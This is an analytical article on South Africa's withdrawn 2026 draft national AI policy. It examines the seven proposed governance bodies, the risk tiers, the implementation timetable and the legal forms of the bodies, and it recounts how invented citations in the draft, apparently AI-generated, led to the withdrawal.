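# The institutions proposed in South Africa's withdrawn 2026 draft AI policy

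## How the draft policy was published and withdrawn

On 10 April 2026 the South African government published its first draft national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) for public comment. The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), proposed seven new bodies to govern AI, including a coordinating commission, a regulator and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI systems. The government had created none of these bodies when the responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, announced on 26 April that he was withdrawing the draft because its reference list contained academic articles that do not exist.

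### What a national policy can and cannot do

Section 85(2) of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* lists the ways in which the President and Cabinet exercise executive authority. These include developing and implementing national policy, and preparing and initiating legislation. Malatsi published the draft under the policy power, so it was a statement of what the government meant to do, and mostly an instruction to the government itself. A bill, by contrast, goes to Parliament, and everyone has to obey it if Parliament passes it.

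In *Akani Garden Route (Pty) Ltd v Pinnacle Point Casino (Pty) Ltd* (2001), the Supreme Court of Appeal held that the provincial cabinet of the Western Cape could not issue a policy to take over a power that the provincial gambling statute had given to the gambling board. The cabinet's "policy determination" required the winning bidder for a casino licence to lodge bank guarantees within seven days. Pinnacle Point won the bidding but could not produce a guarantee, even after several extensions, and the board gave its place to the runner-up, Akani. Akani cited the policy to defend the switch, but lost because the statute had given the power to demand guarantees to the board.

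Judge Harms, who wrote the judgment, called it obvious that laws, regulations and rules are legislative instruments and that policy determinations are not. A government that wants its policy to bind the public should normally put it into a legislative instrument, and a policy can never override or amend a law.

If Cabinet had adopted the draft AI policy unchanged, an AI regulator relying on the policy alone could have published guidance and invited companies to submit to an audit. It could not have fined a company that declined, forced it to open its records, or required companies to hold a licence to do business. Those powers would have required Parliament to pass or amend an Act, or a minister to make regulations under an existing Act that allowed them.

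Harms wrote "normally", and there are exceptions. Fuo (2013), in *Constitutional Basis for the Enforcement of "Executive" Policies*, drew on South African scholars of public administration to sort policies by their legal status. He classed all White Papers as policies that set out a government's vision, which are unenforceable whatever they contain. A policy that a minister or municipality adopts because an Act calls for it can have the force of law. Fuo's main example is the municipal policies that give poor households a basic supply of water and electricity. In the notice that accompanied the AI draft, Malatsi cited the Constitution but no Act, which puts the draft in the same class as White Papers.

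The DCDT mostly wrote as if it understood that a policy is not legislation. Section 3.3 describes the policy as a basis for regulations and "potentially future AI legislation", and section 9.4.1.1 lists legislation as an option for sectors where it might be appropriate. But one sentence in section 4 says the guidelines in the policy "must be followed". On the reasoning in *Akani*, that sentence could not have bound a private company even if the policy had been adopted.

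The draft policy was never adopted. Cabinet had approved it only for public comment, an earlier step. On 4 May 2026, the law firm DLA Piper told its clients in *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* that South Africa had no specific AI policy or regulation. General law still applied to AI systems, including the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), the country's data protection statute.

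### From the 2024 framework to the gazette

The draft grew out of a shorter document, the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* of August 2024, which the DCDT presented as a first step towards a policy. The framework describes how South African policies are made. Officials first formulate a policy by diagnosing a problem and gathering evidence. In the second stage, adoption, the draft goes through consultation, committees of ministers and senior officials, and Cabinet. The government allocates money and staff and sets up institutions only in the third stage, implementation, which is followed by monitoring and evaluation. By this account, the AI policy was still in the second stage when Malatsi withdrew it, and the seven proposed bodies would have been set up in the third.

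The framework said little about institutions. *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, a critique on the website of South Africa's Press Council, faulted it for assigning no specific responsibilities. The critique also found too little detail on who would sit on a proposed platform to guide implementation, or how that platform would make decisions. It urged the government to start setting out institutional arrangements, but warned of strained budgets and unclear funding for new structures.

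The DCDT received 32 submissions on the framework. The draft's reference list includes submissions from the banking and insurance associations, Microsoft, Huawei, the state electricity company Eskom, the City of Cape Town, a university centre for children's rights, and the Information Regulator, which enforces the country's data protection and access-to-information laws. The department also consulted other parts of government through the Cabinet clusters, groups of ministries with related work. In February 2026, it briefed the parliamentary committee that oversees it, according to Fasken's *AI regulation progress in South Africa* (2026).

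Cabinet approved the draft for comment on 25 March 2026. The gazette notice mentions this decision together with a special sitting on 1 April. The draft appeared as Notice 3880 in Government Gazette 54477 on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June.

In an explanatory note at the front of the draft, the DCDT called it a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure", and said that it reflected the government's current thinking and might not match the final approach. The department said it had deliberately left phrases such as "establish guidelines/standards" open-ended so that industry and subject experts could help settle the definitions.

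This makes the draft hard to judge, because a missing detail might be an oversight or a question that the DCDT wanted the public to answer. Still, the note does not justify every omission, since readers can comment on a proposed regulator only if they have some idea of what it would do and on whose authority. The draft's entries for the new bodies are only a few lines each.

### The seven bodies in section 4.6

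The fullest list of new institutions stands in section 4.6 of the draft:

- **National AI Commission**, also called the National AI Office: would coordinate AI policy and its implementation, bring together government, industry and civil society, and monitor progress.
- **AI Ethics Board**: would "enforce ethical governance" and consider questions of bias, privacy and fairness.
- **AI Regulatory Authority**: would monitor compliance, audit AI systems and issue certifications.
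- **AI Ombudsperson Office**: would let people challenge decisions that AI systems have made about them, and obtain redress.
- **AI Insurance Superfund**: would compensate people or entities for harm from AI where it is difficult to determine who is liable, on the model of the Road Accident Fund, the state fund for people injured on South African roads.
- **National AI Safety Institute**: would work with similar institutes abroad on the science of AI safety and issue safety guidelines.
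- **Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre**: would monitor the delivery of services across government and society, with the aim of making it more efficient.

TechCentral, a South African technology news site, counted the same seven on the day of publication, but other reports gave different numbers. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) lists three: the commission, the ethics board and the regulatory authority. These are also the only three in the list of policy objectives in section 4.2 of the draft. DLA Piper listed four and treated the Superfund separately. ITEdgeNews' *South Africa's draft national artificial intelligence policy published for public comment* lists six, "among other structures". Claw Times, relaying a Sunday Times report of 18 April, gave the highest figure, more than eleven, but named only six and attributed the draft to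 the wrong department.

It is easy to reach a count of eleven, because the text mentions further bodies elsewhere. Section 4.7 mentions an "AI Regulatory Council", which may be the Regulatory Authority under another name. The same section describes a National AI Regulatory Forum, where the DCDT would bring existing regulators together. In section 9.4.2 the department proposed an independent body to certify high-stakes AI applications, although it had already given certification to the Regulatory Authority. Section 9.3.3 raises the question of whether South Africa needs a professional body to accredit people who work in AI.

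Seven is a better count than the eleven reached by including those four. The forum is a place for existing regulators to meet, the council and the certifying body look like duplicates, and the professional body appeared only as a question. Also counting the research centres and "Centres of Excellence" in section 9.2.1 would bring the total above eleven.

### The invented references

About two weeks after the draft was published, News24 reporters checked its 67 references. Their article, *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), reported that at least six were made up. One cited an "AI Policy Journal" that News24 could not find. Others attributed non-existent articles to real journals. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* said that nobody with the supposed first author's surname had ever published there, and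 editors at two other journals said that they could not find, or had never published, the articles attributed to their journals. News24 thought the most likely cause was an AI "hallucination", in which a tool produces plausible but false output.

Six of the 67 entries in the reference list, about 9%, were invented. The share is higher among research sources, because 28 of the entries are submissions on the 2024 framework. Without those, it is six of 39, or about 15%. DLA Piper, which counted only the references to academic sources, later put the invented share at "at least 10%".

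The DCDT at first told News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" and that these did not affect the substance or direction of the policy. On 26 April, however, Malatsi posted a statement on X, which SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported the same day. He said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. The most plausible explanation, he said, was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

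The formal withdrawal took until June. On 5 June the Minister in the Presidency, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, announced that Cabinet had approved it. According to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), she said the purpose was to rework the policy so that it would achieve its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. Malatsi had signed the withdrawal notice on 4 June, and it appeared in the gazette of 12 June as the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The notice withdrew the draft "in its entirety" from that date and gave no reason. The original comment period had ended two days earlier.

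The draft was withdrawn because of its references. In these statements, neither minister objected to the commission, the Superfund or any other proposed body. The invented articles did not visibly support the proposals either. Most of the draft's 24 footnotes are attached to definitions of AI and machine learning, and none cites any of the five fake articles that News24 described. Section 4.6 has no footnotes. The DCDT could have deleted every invented entry without changing the text about the seven bodies, which is roughly what it claimed when it first replied to News24.

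That defence is limited, because section 4.6 cites no real sources either. The DCDT gave no study, cost estimate or foreign precedent there for any of the seven institutions, apart from naming the Road Accident Fund as a model. News24 asked whether the department had used an AI tool to write the body of the draft as well as the citations, but the reply it reported did not settle the question. Malatsi's explanation covered only the citations. DLA Piper took the fake references as a sign that AI tools had generated the draft itself, which is possible, but a bad reference list is weak evidence for it. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University who helped News24 with its checks, made the more modest point that people would now doubt the whole document as well as its references.

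It is uncertain how much of the proposals will survive. Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) argued that the fundamental direction would probably not change much, because the 2024 framework still stood and would shape the next draft. That is a reasonable guess about principles such as fairness and human oversight, but a less safe one about the seven bodies, since the framework had left institutional arrangements largely open. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported that by mid-June the DCDT had suspended two officials as a precaution while its internal investigation continued, and was preparing a redraft.

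## The six pillars and the three-year plan

Section 9 fills nearly half of the draft's 86 pages. In it, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies grouped its plans for AI under six "strategic pillars" and divided these into fourteen "strategic building blocks". Each building block has an aim, a few paragraphs of explanation and a list of measures. The proposed institutions are scattered through these lists, among measures on school curricula, satellite internet and indigenous languages.

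| Pillar | Building blocks | One proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and Talent Development | Education, training and industry collaboration; digital infrastructure | Standardise AI qualifications and job roles with the Quality Council for Trades and Occupations |
| AI for Inclusive Growth and Job Creation | Research, development and innovation; AI for start-ups and small businesses | Create legal exemptions that let government buy directly from small firms and youth-led start-ups |
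| Responsible Governance | Safety and security; privacy and data protection; professional responsibility | Write a code of conduct for AI professionals |
| Ethical and Inclusive AI | Ethical AI guidelines development; fairness and mitigating bias | Require gender and human rights impact assessments |
| Cultural Preservation and International Integration | Promotion of cultural and human values; global collaboration and competitiveness | Use AI to translate between the 12 official languages in real time |
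| Human-Centred Deployment | Human control of technology; transparency and sufficient explainability; public sector implementation | Require organisations to notify people in plain language when an AI system affects them |

The Minister in the Presidency named the same six pillars to journalists on 2 April, according to SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026). Five weeks earlier, the DCDT had presented only five to Parliament, with none on inclusive growth and job creation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). TechCentral reported "14 pillars" from the same February briefing, which matches the number of building blocks. The DCDT probably regrouped material it already had.

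### Where the seven bodies sit

The Superfund and the National AI Safety Institute belong to Responsible Governance. The layout of section 9.3.1.1 makes both sub-items of a measure to strengthen the Information Regulator against misinformation and give people legal recourse against deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). This placement is strange because, although a compensation fund might help the victim of an anonymous deepfake, the DCDT described a fund for every kind of AI harm where liability is hard to determine.

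The National AI Commission, AI Ethics Board, AI Regulatory Authority and AI Ombudsperson are in section 9.4.1.1, under Ethical and Inclusive AI. Their building block is about writing ethical guidelines, but the Regulatory Authority would audit companies. The draft also lists the Ombudsperson, who would offer redress to people harmed by AI decisions, separately from the Superfund, which would pay compensation. Neither entry mentions the other body, so it is unclear which one an injured person should approach first.

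The DCDT used the name "Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre" only in section 4.6. It described the centre's task again in section 9.6.3.1, under Human-Centred Deployment, but there it wrote of "centres and systems" in the plural. The building block in that section concerns the government's own use of AI, which suits the centre because it would use AI to monitor public services, while the other six bodies would coordinate, oversee or research AI or deal with the harm it causes.

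### How the draft sorts AI systems by risk

A risk-based approach sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. The DCDT adopted this approach in section 7.3 and acknowledged "some inspiration" from the European Union's AI Act. The EU law bans a list of practices, places heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, and requires little or nothing of most other systems.

The draft has risk tiers but no such lists. The explanatory note at the front names four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, medium and low. The main text deals almost entirely with high-risk systems and never identifies which uses would be unacceptable. The nearest thing to a ban is a line in section 9.3.1.1 about preventing AI systems from exploiting children's behaviour for commercial gain.

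The DCDT did at least give examples of high-risk systems. Section 9.4.1.1 lists systems that control water supply, energy grids and emergency responses, along with "consumer decision-making systems". Section 7.1 adds credit scoring, law enforcement and healthcare. Most of these are sensible, but "consumer decision-making systems" could cover anything from loan approvals to an online shop's product recommendations, so a company could not tell from the draft whether its product counted as high-risk.

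Developers of systems labelled high-risk would have had to make their outputs understandable to the people affected and open the systems to audit. Section 8.3 adds periodic independent certification for "high-stakes" applications, a term the DCDT never distinguished from "high-risk". Section 9.6.2.1 lists a licence as an option. Other systems would have faced "proportional controls", which section 9.4.1.1 does not define.

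Read literally, section 9.4.1 abandons the draft's proportional approach. It would require an assessment of effects on gender equality and human rights for "all AI systems, particularly in high-risk domains", which would include a spelling checker. The DCDT probably meant something narrower, since section 9.6.2 warns against burdening lower-risk applications. But section 4.6 assigns these assessments to the Regulatory Authority, so the size of that body depends heavily on which reading is right.

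Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks, pose a further difficulty. The same model can draft an email or help diagnose a patient, so sorting by use doesn't settle what to require of the model's developer. In section 9.2.1.1, the DCDT acknowledged that some of these models pose unpredictable risks and need different regulatory thresholds, but it left those thresholds to later policy.

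### Four options, and a recommendation to combine them

Risk tiers determine which systems get the strictest rules. In Section 5, the DCDT set out four approaches to what the rules should try to achieve, each with its drawbacks.

An ethics-first approach would impose strict safeguards, such as an ethics checklist at every stage of development. The DCDT thought this suited a country with South Africa's history of discrimination and would build public trust. It also saw that compliance costs could slow innovation and delay useful systems in education and law enforcement. A flexible approach would phase rules in and let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, in "sandboxes". That could attract start-ups and teach regulators about new products early, but regulators might miss dangers, and standards might differ between sectors.

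The economic approach would put money and training into uses of AI that raise productivity in mining, agriculture and public administration. Jobs could disappear, however, and the gains could go to only a few sectors or regions. Finally, South Africa could align itself with global standards such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This might bring investment and influence, but also rules that fit local needs badly.

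The DCDT recommended combining all four approaches, "depending on the innovation and safety needs of each sector". This is partly reasonable, because a country can follow the OECD principles and run sandboxes at the same time, and the economic option is mostly about spending, so it hardly conflicts with the others. But the first two approaches conflict as the DCDT describes them. For example, someone has to decide whether a new diagnostic tool goes through every ethical check before a hospital uses it or enters a supervised trial first. The draft does not match any sector to an approach, even though section 3.2 singles out education, healthcare and agriculture as critical sectors.

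The choice also affects which institutions the country needs. Strict ethical safeguards require auditors and someone to hear complaints. Sandboxes require regulators who know the industry well, and those may already exist. An economic strategy could run largely through the departments and funding agencies in section 4.5. The DCDT recommended all of these approaches, so it didn't have to say which of the seven bodies mattered most.

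Section 9 makes the position less clear. At the end of section 5, the DCDT mentioned three further approaches: regulation by broad principles, regulation by "guardrails", and a "just AI" approach aimed at reducing inequality. It said the best policy and strategy had to be clear before anyone considered these. Yet in section 9.4.1.1 the policy "advocates for" all three, labelling each an "OPTION".

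### The plan, year by year

The explanatory note contains a three-year plan that follows the government's financial years, which run from 1 April to 31 March.

In Year 1, 2025/26, the DCDT was to finalise the policy, identify and publish draft rules against unacceptable risks, and start work on guidelines. Year 1 ended on 31 March 2026, ten days before the draft policy appeared in the gazette, so the deadline for finalising it had passed before the public could read it. Cabinet had approved the draft for comment only six days before the year ended, and the comment period was to run ten weeks into Year 2. The draft rules on unacceptable risks were also late. The law firm Michalsons told its readers to expect them by late 2026.

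Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* told clients that the process had entered Year 2 but did not mention that Year 1 was unfinished. It forecast a final policy by the end of 2026/27, a year after the date in the plan.

Year 2, 2026/27, had five items:

- publish the guidelines;
- implement the key rules for high-risk uses;
- identify and publish draft rules for medium-risk and low-risk uses;
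- develop and adopt AI strategies for individual sectors;
- begin designing the institutions and the approach to funding them, and secure the funding.

For the sector strategies, the DCDT planned working groups to write roadmaps. It named manufacturing, energy, infrastructure, transport and trade, with other sectors to follow where needed. The named sectors include none of the three critical sectors in section 3.2.

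Draft rules against unacceptable risks would appear in Year 1, and rules for high-risk uses would come into force in Year 2. The plan includes no later step to bring the first set into force and no earlier step for the DCDT to publish the second in draft. The department may have used "unacceptable" and "high-risk" for the same systems, in which case the two items are the draft and final versions of the same rules. If it meant two of the four separate tiers that the note names, binding rules against unacceptable risks would have come in Year 3 at the earliest, after those for high-risk uses.

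The only item for year 3, 2027/28, was the "full implementation of outstanding policy interventions", updated if the technology had changed. This included opening all seven bodies and carrying out most of the measures in section 9. Some of those measures, such as national data centres, would normally take far longer than a year.

Section 8.4 provides for a comprehensive review every three years, or earlier after a significant technological or legislative shift. If the DCDT had adopted the policy by March 2026 as planned, the first regular review would have been due by March 2029. Bodies that opened during Year 3 would then have been between one and two years old, leaving reviewers little record to judge them on. The draft does not define what counts as a significant shift or specify who could declare one to trigger an earlier review.

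### Who would have enforced the high-risk rules?

The plan's most serious problem is that rules for high-risk uses were to take effect in Year 2, when the DCDT would only be starting to design the institutions and seek funding for them. The Regulatory Authority, which was supposed to monitor compliance and carry out audits, could hardly have existed before Year 3.

The DCDT could not have filled the gap alone. Section 4.5 makes it responsible for overseeing compliance, but a policy would not have given it the power to fine anyone. The rules would have needed a basis in legislation by March 2027, but the draft treats legislation as optional and identifies no regulations for any minister to make.

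The department seems to have intended to rely on existing regulators. *Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that at the briefing on 24 February, a deputy director-general, Mlindi Mashologu, told MPs that no single entity would regulate AI. He mentioned the communications regulator (ICASA) and the Information Regulator. Baker McKenzie took this as a decision not to create a single AI regulator and called it perhaps the most significant structural news of the day. Neither account, nor TechCentral's, mentions the Regulatory Authority, the Superfund or any other new body the DCDT proposed six weeks later.

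Existing regulators could have enforced some of the rules. Financial regulators already oversee banks' credit-scoring systems, and ICASA licenses telecoms companies. But the members that section 4.7 lists for the National AI Regulatory Forum leave some of the DCDT's own examples of high-risk uses without a regulator. The list includes regulators for communications, personal data, competition and finance, plus a research council and the trade department, but no regulator for health, energy, water or policing. The Information Regulator could check how a hospital's AI system handles patient records, but not whether its diagnoses are accurate.

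The DCDT named no interim enforcer in the explanatory note and set out no handover to the new authority. Governments often start with their existing regulators and build a specialised one later, which would have been a sound plan and cheaper in the short run. But if existing regulators could have managed the most dangerous permitted uses on their own in Year 2, the DCDT needed to explain what a separate authority would add in Year 3.

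### The timetable that Parliament heard

The dates that the DCDT gave MPs in February differ from those it published in April:

| Step | Explanatory note, April 2026 | Briefing to Parliament, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final policy | 2025/26 | 2026/27 |
| Guidelines | 2026/27 | By 2027/28 |
| Rules for high-risk uses | In force in 2026/27 | Regulations by 2027/28 |
| Sector strategies | 2026/27 | From 2027/28 |
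| Design and funding of new bodies | Begins in 2026/27 | No date reported |

The three-year plan was published after the February timetable but has earlier dates. The DCDT most likely wrote the plan for an older version of the draft and never updated it. Moving every item a year later removes most of the conflict with the timetable, but it does not help with enforcement, because the high-risk rules would still take effect while the department was designing the institutions.

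Even the February dates were too slow for some MPs, who asked whether the department could finish before 2027/28. Mzekandaba reported Mashologu's reply that the final policy could be ready by the middle of the 2026/27 financial year if the draft was gazetted in March. The department also promised a working forum of regulators, which TechCentral reported was planned for July to December "next year". That could mean 2027 or, if the official meant the next financial year, 2026. If it meant 2027, the regulators would have started meeting formally only after the plan's date for the high-risk rules.

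The withdrawal made both timetables obsolete. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* that the DCDT told MPs in May it would take a revised draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. Malatsi still hoped to finish by the end of March, although a 60-day comment period starting in January would leave a few weeks at most to deal with the responses. He had appointed an expert panel, chaired by the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, to advise on the redraft. Its terms of reference allow it to recommend removing parts of the old policy, so the new draft could propose fewer than seven bodies.

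By September the target had slipped. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported that Malatsi had committed to putting the new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year. Public comment will come only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. On that schedule, the government is unlikely to have a final policy before 2027/28, the year the original plan set for full implementation. If the DCDT still designs institutions the year after it finalises the policy, work on any new bodies would begin in 2028/29.

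## The National AI Commission and the AI Ethics Board

The DCDT proposed two bodies to set the direction of AI governance. A National AI Commission would coordinate policy, and an AI Ethics Board would deal with questions such as bias. Section 4.6 of the draft has a paragraph on each body that describes its tasks and legal form, but not who would sit on it or what it could require anyone to do.

### The Commission and the department

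The DCDT proposed the Commission because AI changes quickly and someone has to keep refining the policy. It wanted a "dedicated, standalone office" and wrote in section 9.4.1.1 that this office should be the "nerve-centre" of the country's AI measures.

In section 4.5, just before the list of new bodies, the department had given itself much of the Commission's work:

| Task | DCDT (section 4.5) | Commission (section 4.6) |
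|---|---|---|
| Policy | Lead the development and implementation of the national AI policy | Coordinate refinements, implementation and further policy development |
| Stakeholders | Facilitate public-private partnerships | Bring together government, industry and civil society |
| Monitoring | Monitor the strategies of provinces, sectors and industries | Monitor progress |
| Disputes | Find solutions when sectors disagree | None mentioned |
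| Compliance | Oversee compliance with AI regulation | None mentioned |

The Commission's only clear addition is a formal role for civil society. Section 8.1 also mentions a "coordinating facility" with civil society representation, which could be the Commission under another name or something else, so that role may not be unique to the Commission. The DCDT would also run the sector working groups and coordinate the National AI Regulatory Forum.

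The DCDT could sensibly make the decisions while the Commission runs the consultations and reports on what departments have done. The reporting would probably be the most useful part, since a department that leads a policy is badly placed to judge whether it is working. The Commission would need access to departments' records and freedom to publish unfavourable findings, and the draft provides for neither. Cabinet could fix this without legislation by instructing national departments to report to the Commission every year.

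The Commission's rank is a harder problem. The DCDT acknowledged in its explanatory note that many of the measures fall under other departments. A Commission answering to the communications minister would have to coordinate health, policing and education, whose ministers are his equals in Cabinet. It could complain if the health department ignored it, but it could not force the department to act.

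The draft policy also does not specify the membership, although the critique on the Press Council's website had pointed out the same gap in the 2024 framework. The DCDT named three groups that would give the Commission input, but did not say whether they could vote or only comment.

The DCDT suggested that the Commission could house some of the other new institutions "through various arrangements". If this means sharing a building, a payroll and IT staff, it would save money at little risk. Putting the other bodies under one chief executive would be worse, especially for the Ombudsperson, because the Commission would be coordinating the government's adoption of AI while the Ombudsperson heard complaints about some of the same systems.

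### What happened to an earlier commission

South Africa has already had a commission with more political weight. In 2019 President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a term for the spread of technologies such as AI and robotics. He chaired the commission, with the AI researcher Tshilidzi Marwala as his deputy. Its task was to advise him and the rest of the government on policies, strategies and action plans, according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa receives draft Diagnostic Report on the Fourth Industrial Revolution*.

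The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020) records that the commission's members, drawn from academia, business and civil society, began work in May 2019 and that Ramaphosa received their report about 15 months later, on 6 August 2020. Mzekandaba's *It's time for a revolution* (2020) reports that Cabinet then approved publication and that the report appeared in the gazette of 23 October.

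Its advice fared less well. IOL's *Fourth industrial revolution presidential commission hands over landmark report to Ramaphosa* describes a commission of 30 members and a report with eight key recommendations, including a national AI institute and a national data centre. The institute exists, and *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens* (Chiwewe and Marivate, 2025) lists it among the country's achievements in AI. But more than five years after the commission reported, the DCDT's 2026 draft still proposed to review the institute's mandate and make sure it had enough money and staff (section 9.1.1.1), and called for a plan for national data centres (section 9.1.2.1).

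The commission's job was to advise, so this was not really its fault. But it suggests that good advice and having the President as chair are not enough to get things built. The National AI Commission would improve on the earlier commission in one respect, because a permanent body with a duty to monitor progress could have pointed out every year that there was no data centre. But it would have no money to pay for one, and other ministers would find it easier to ignore without the President as chair.

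The European Union set up its AI Office differently. The European Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, within the directorate-general that handles digital policy, and it has no separate legal personality. The office helps national authorities apply the EU's AI Act consistently and supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand information from those developers and fine them, and the office does this work on the Commission's behalf.

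South Africa could copy the coordinating part of this at low cost by setting up a unit in the Presidency or the DCDT. The unit would need no board or company registration, and Cabinet could move or close it if it failed. It would be less independent than the "standalone office" in the draft, but a coordinator needs access to ministers more than independence from them. The case for independence is much stronger for the Ethics Board.

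### What the Ethics Board could enforce

The Ethics Board's main task was "to enforce ethical governance", but the DCDT named no sanctions, no complaints procedure and no rules that a company could break.

Other parts of the draft describe these roles inconsistently. Section 4.2 uses the milder phrase "oversee and guide". Section 7.1 gives the Ethics Board and the Regulatory Authority the jobs of monitoring compliance, carrying out audits and ensuring that automated decisions are lawful and open to challenge, without dividing these jobs between them. Section 4.6 assigns audits to the Regulatory Authority alone. The most natural reading is that the Ethics Board would write the standards and the authority would check whether companies met them, but the DCDT never said so.

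Law firms did not clear this up. Webber Wentzel's *Draft national AI policy* (2026) repeats the phrase about enforcing ethical governance almost word for word and describes the Commission and the Ethics Board as regulatory bodies, although section 4.6 gives the Commission no regulatory task. Bowmans' *South Africa* (2026) only names the Ethics Board in a list of proposed institutions.

A board without legal powers can still put some pressure on companies. It could publish its findings and name the companies involved. It could also invite companies to sign a code and accept its rulings, as South African publications do when they join the Press Council. Government purchasing might put more pressure on companies, because departments could write the board's guidelines into their contracts and cancel the contract of any supplier that broke them.

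All of these would leave large gaps. A lender that sells nothing to the state and never signs the code could keep using a biased credit-scoring system, regardless of the board's view. The DCDT gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use.

Under the draft, the AI Ethics Board would take input from "companies-based ethics boards" when it reviewed its guidelines. The draft does not define these, and few South African companies are likely to have a board devoted to AI ethics. The nearest common equivalent is the social and ethics committee, which the Companies Act of 2008 requires listed companies, state-owned companies and other large ones to have. These committees monitor matters such as discrimination, consumer relations and the environment. AI could fall under several of these, but a committee that meets a few times a year may know little about the company's software.

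The Ethics Board would learn most from companies if they were candid about the uses of AI they had rejected, the failures they had found and the guidelines they could not apply in practice. It would have to ask every company the same questions, protect trade secrets and publish as much of the rest as it could, or it would mostly receive statements of principle from communications departments.

The Ethics Board could also hear disproportionately from large companies. Company ethics committees are the only source of input that the DCDT named for the board, and banks, telecoms companies and multinationals can afford them while a start-up with six employees cannot. The DCDT did not mention workers, borrowers or patients, although it had promised civil society a role in the Commission. Section 9.4.2.1 also calls for people with disabilities to take part in discussions of AI applications that could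 benefit them. The risk of bias is tolerable while companies only comment on guidelines, but it would be much more serious if they also helped to fund the board, as its proposed legal form allows.

### Two kinds of non-profit company

The DCDT used the same sentence to describe the legal form of both bodies. Depending on the relationship between "the Board" and the department, the body would become either a public entity under Schedule 3, which the department described as an "NPC under government influence", or a "more independent" NPC that the state would only partly fund. An NPC is a non-profit company, which may not distribute profits and must spend its income on its stated purpose.

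In the Ethics Board's entry, this sentence follows a suggestion that the board could be a non-profit company, but the DCDT had not mentioned a board or a company in the Commission's entry. "The Board" might mean the Commission's own directors, but more likely someone copied the sentence from the Ethics Board's entry. If so, the department may never have considered what legal form the Commission should take.

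Schedule 3 is a list of organisations at the back of the *Public Finance Management Act 1999* (1999), the statute that governs how the national and provincial governments handle money. Under the Act's definitions, a board, commission, company or fund is a national public entity if it meets three conditions:

- it owes its existence to national legislation;
- all or a substantial part of its money comes from the National Revenue Fund, the state's main account, or from a statutory tax or levy;
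- it is accountable to Parliament.

Government influence is not one of the conditions. The Act defines "ownership control", for example the power to appoint most of the directors, but uses it to identify government businesses. These businesses get most of their income from selling goods or services, and neither AI body would be one.

Some public entities operate under their own Act and others under general law such as the Companies Act, according to the Western Cape Provincial Treasury's *Public Entities Governance Guidelines*. *National Public Entities* lists Business and Arts South Africa, a non-profit company that encourages businesses to sponsor the arts. It also lists the Competition Commission, which investigates cartels under its own Act and is independent by law, so a Schedule 3 listing is compatible with independence.

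Read generously, the DCDT was offering a choice between a non-profit company on the list and one off it. They would differ mainly in who controls the money:

| | On Schedule 3 | Off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | Whoever the founding document names, probably the minister | Whoever the founding document names, possibly the company's members |
| Who approves the budget | The minister, every year | The board |
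| Who pays | Mostly the state | Partly the state, partly others |
| Who audits it | The Auditor-General, or a private firm if the Auditor-General opts out | Usually a private firm, though the Auditor-General may audit any body that receives state funds |
| What the minister can direct | Major transactions, plus anything in the founding document | Conditions on the grant, plus anything in the founding document |

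Under section 54 of the *Public Finance Management Act, 1999*, the board of a listed entity must get its minister's approval before certain transactions, such as setting up another company. Section 53 bars a listed entity from budgeting for a deficit, and from building up a surplus without the Treasury's consent. These rules constrain the entity, but they don't let a minister rewrite an ethical guideline or suppress a report.

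The Ethics Board's independence would depend more on its founding document than on whether it was listed. The Companies Act lets the founders of a non-profit company give a named person the right to appoint and remove directors. If the document gave that right to the minister, an unlisted board would be less independent than a listed one whose members had fixed terms and could be removed only for misconduct. The DCDT mistakenly tied independence to listing and left open how members would be appointed and dismissed, which would largely determine how independent the board was. Section 9.4.1.1 calls for an "independent" Ethics Board, so the draft arguably should not have included the option of government influence.

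If the state funded only part of the board's budget, a compulsory levy on companies could cover the rest, but it would need legislation and, under the definition above, would count towards making the board a public entity. The other options are donations, membership fees and charges for services, and the most likely donors are the companies whose AI systems the board would assess. Those companies would then be paying for the guidelines as well as commenting on them. Full state funding, with a budget fixed for several years, would be safer, even though it would probably put the board on Schedule 3.

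The DCDT also could not keep a body off the list by calling it independent. If the company met the three conditions, its board would have to notify the Treasury so that the finance minister could list it. The Act's definitions do not specify how much funding is "substantial". A company could probably stay off the list if it got 10% of its income from the state, but probably not if it got 70%.

### Setting up a public entity

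The DCDT would have needed the Treasury's written consent to set up either kind of company. Section 38 of the Public Finance Management Act requires the head of a department to get this consent before establishing a new entity. The requirement also applies when the department only initiates the entity's creation, so it would have covered an "independent" company.

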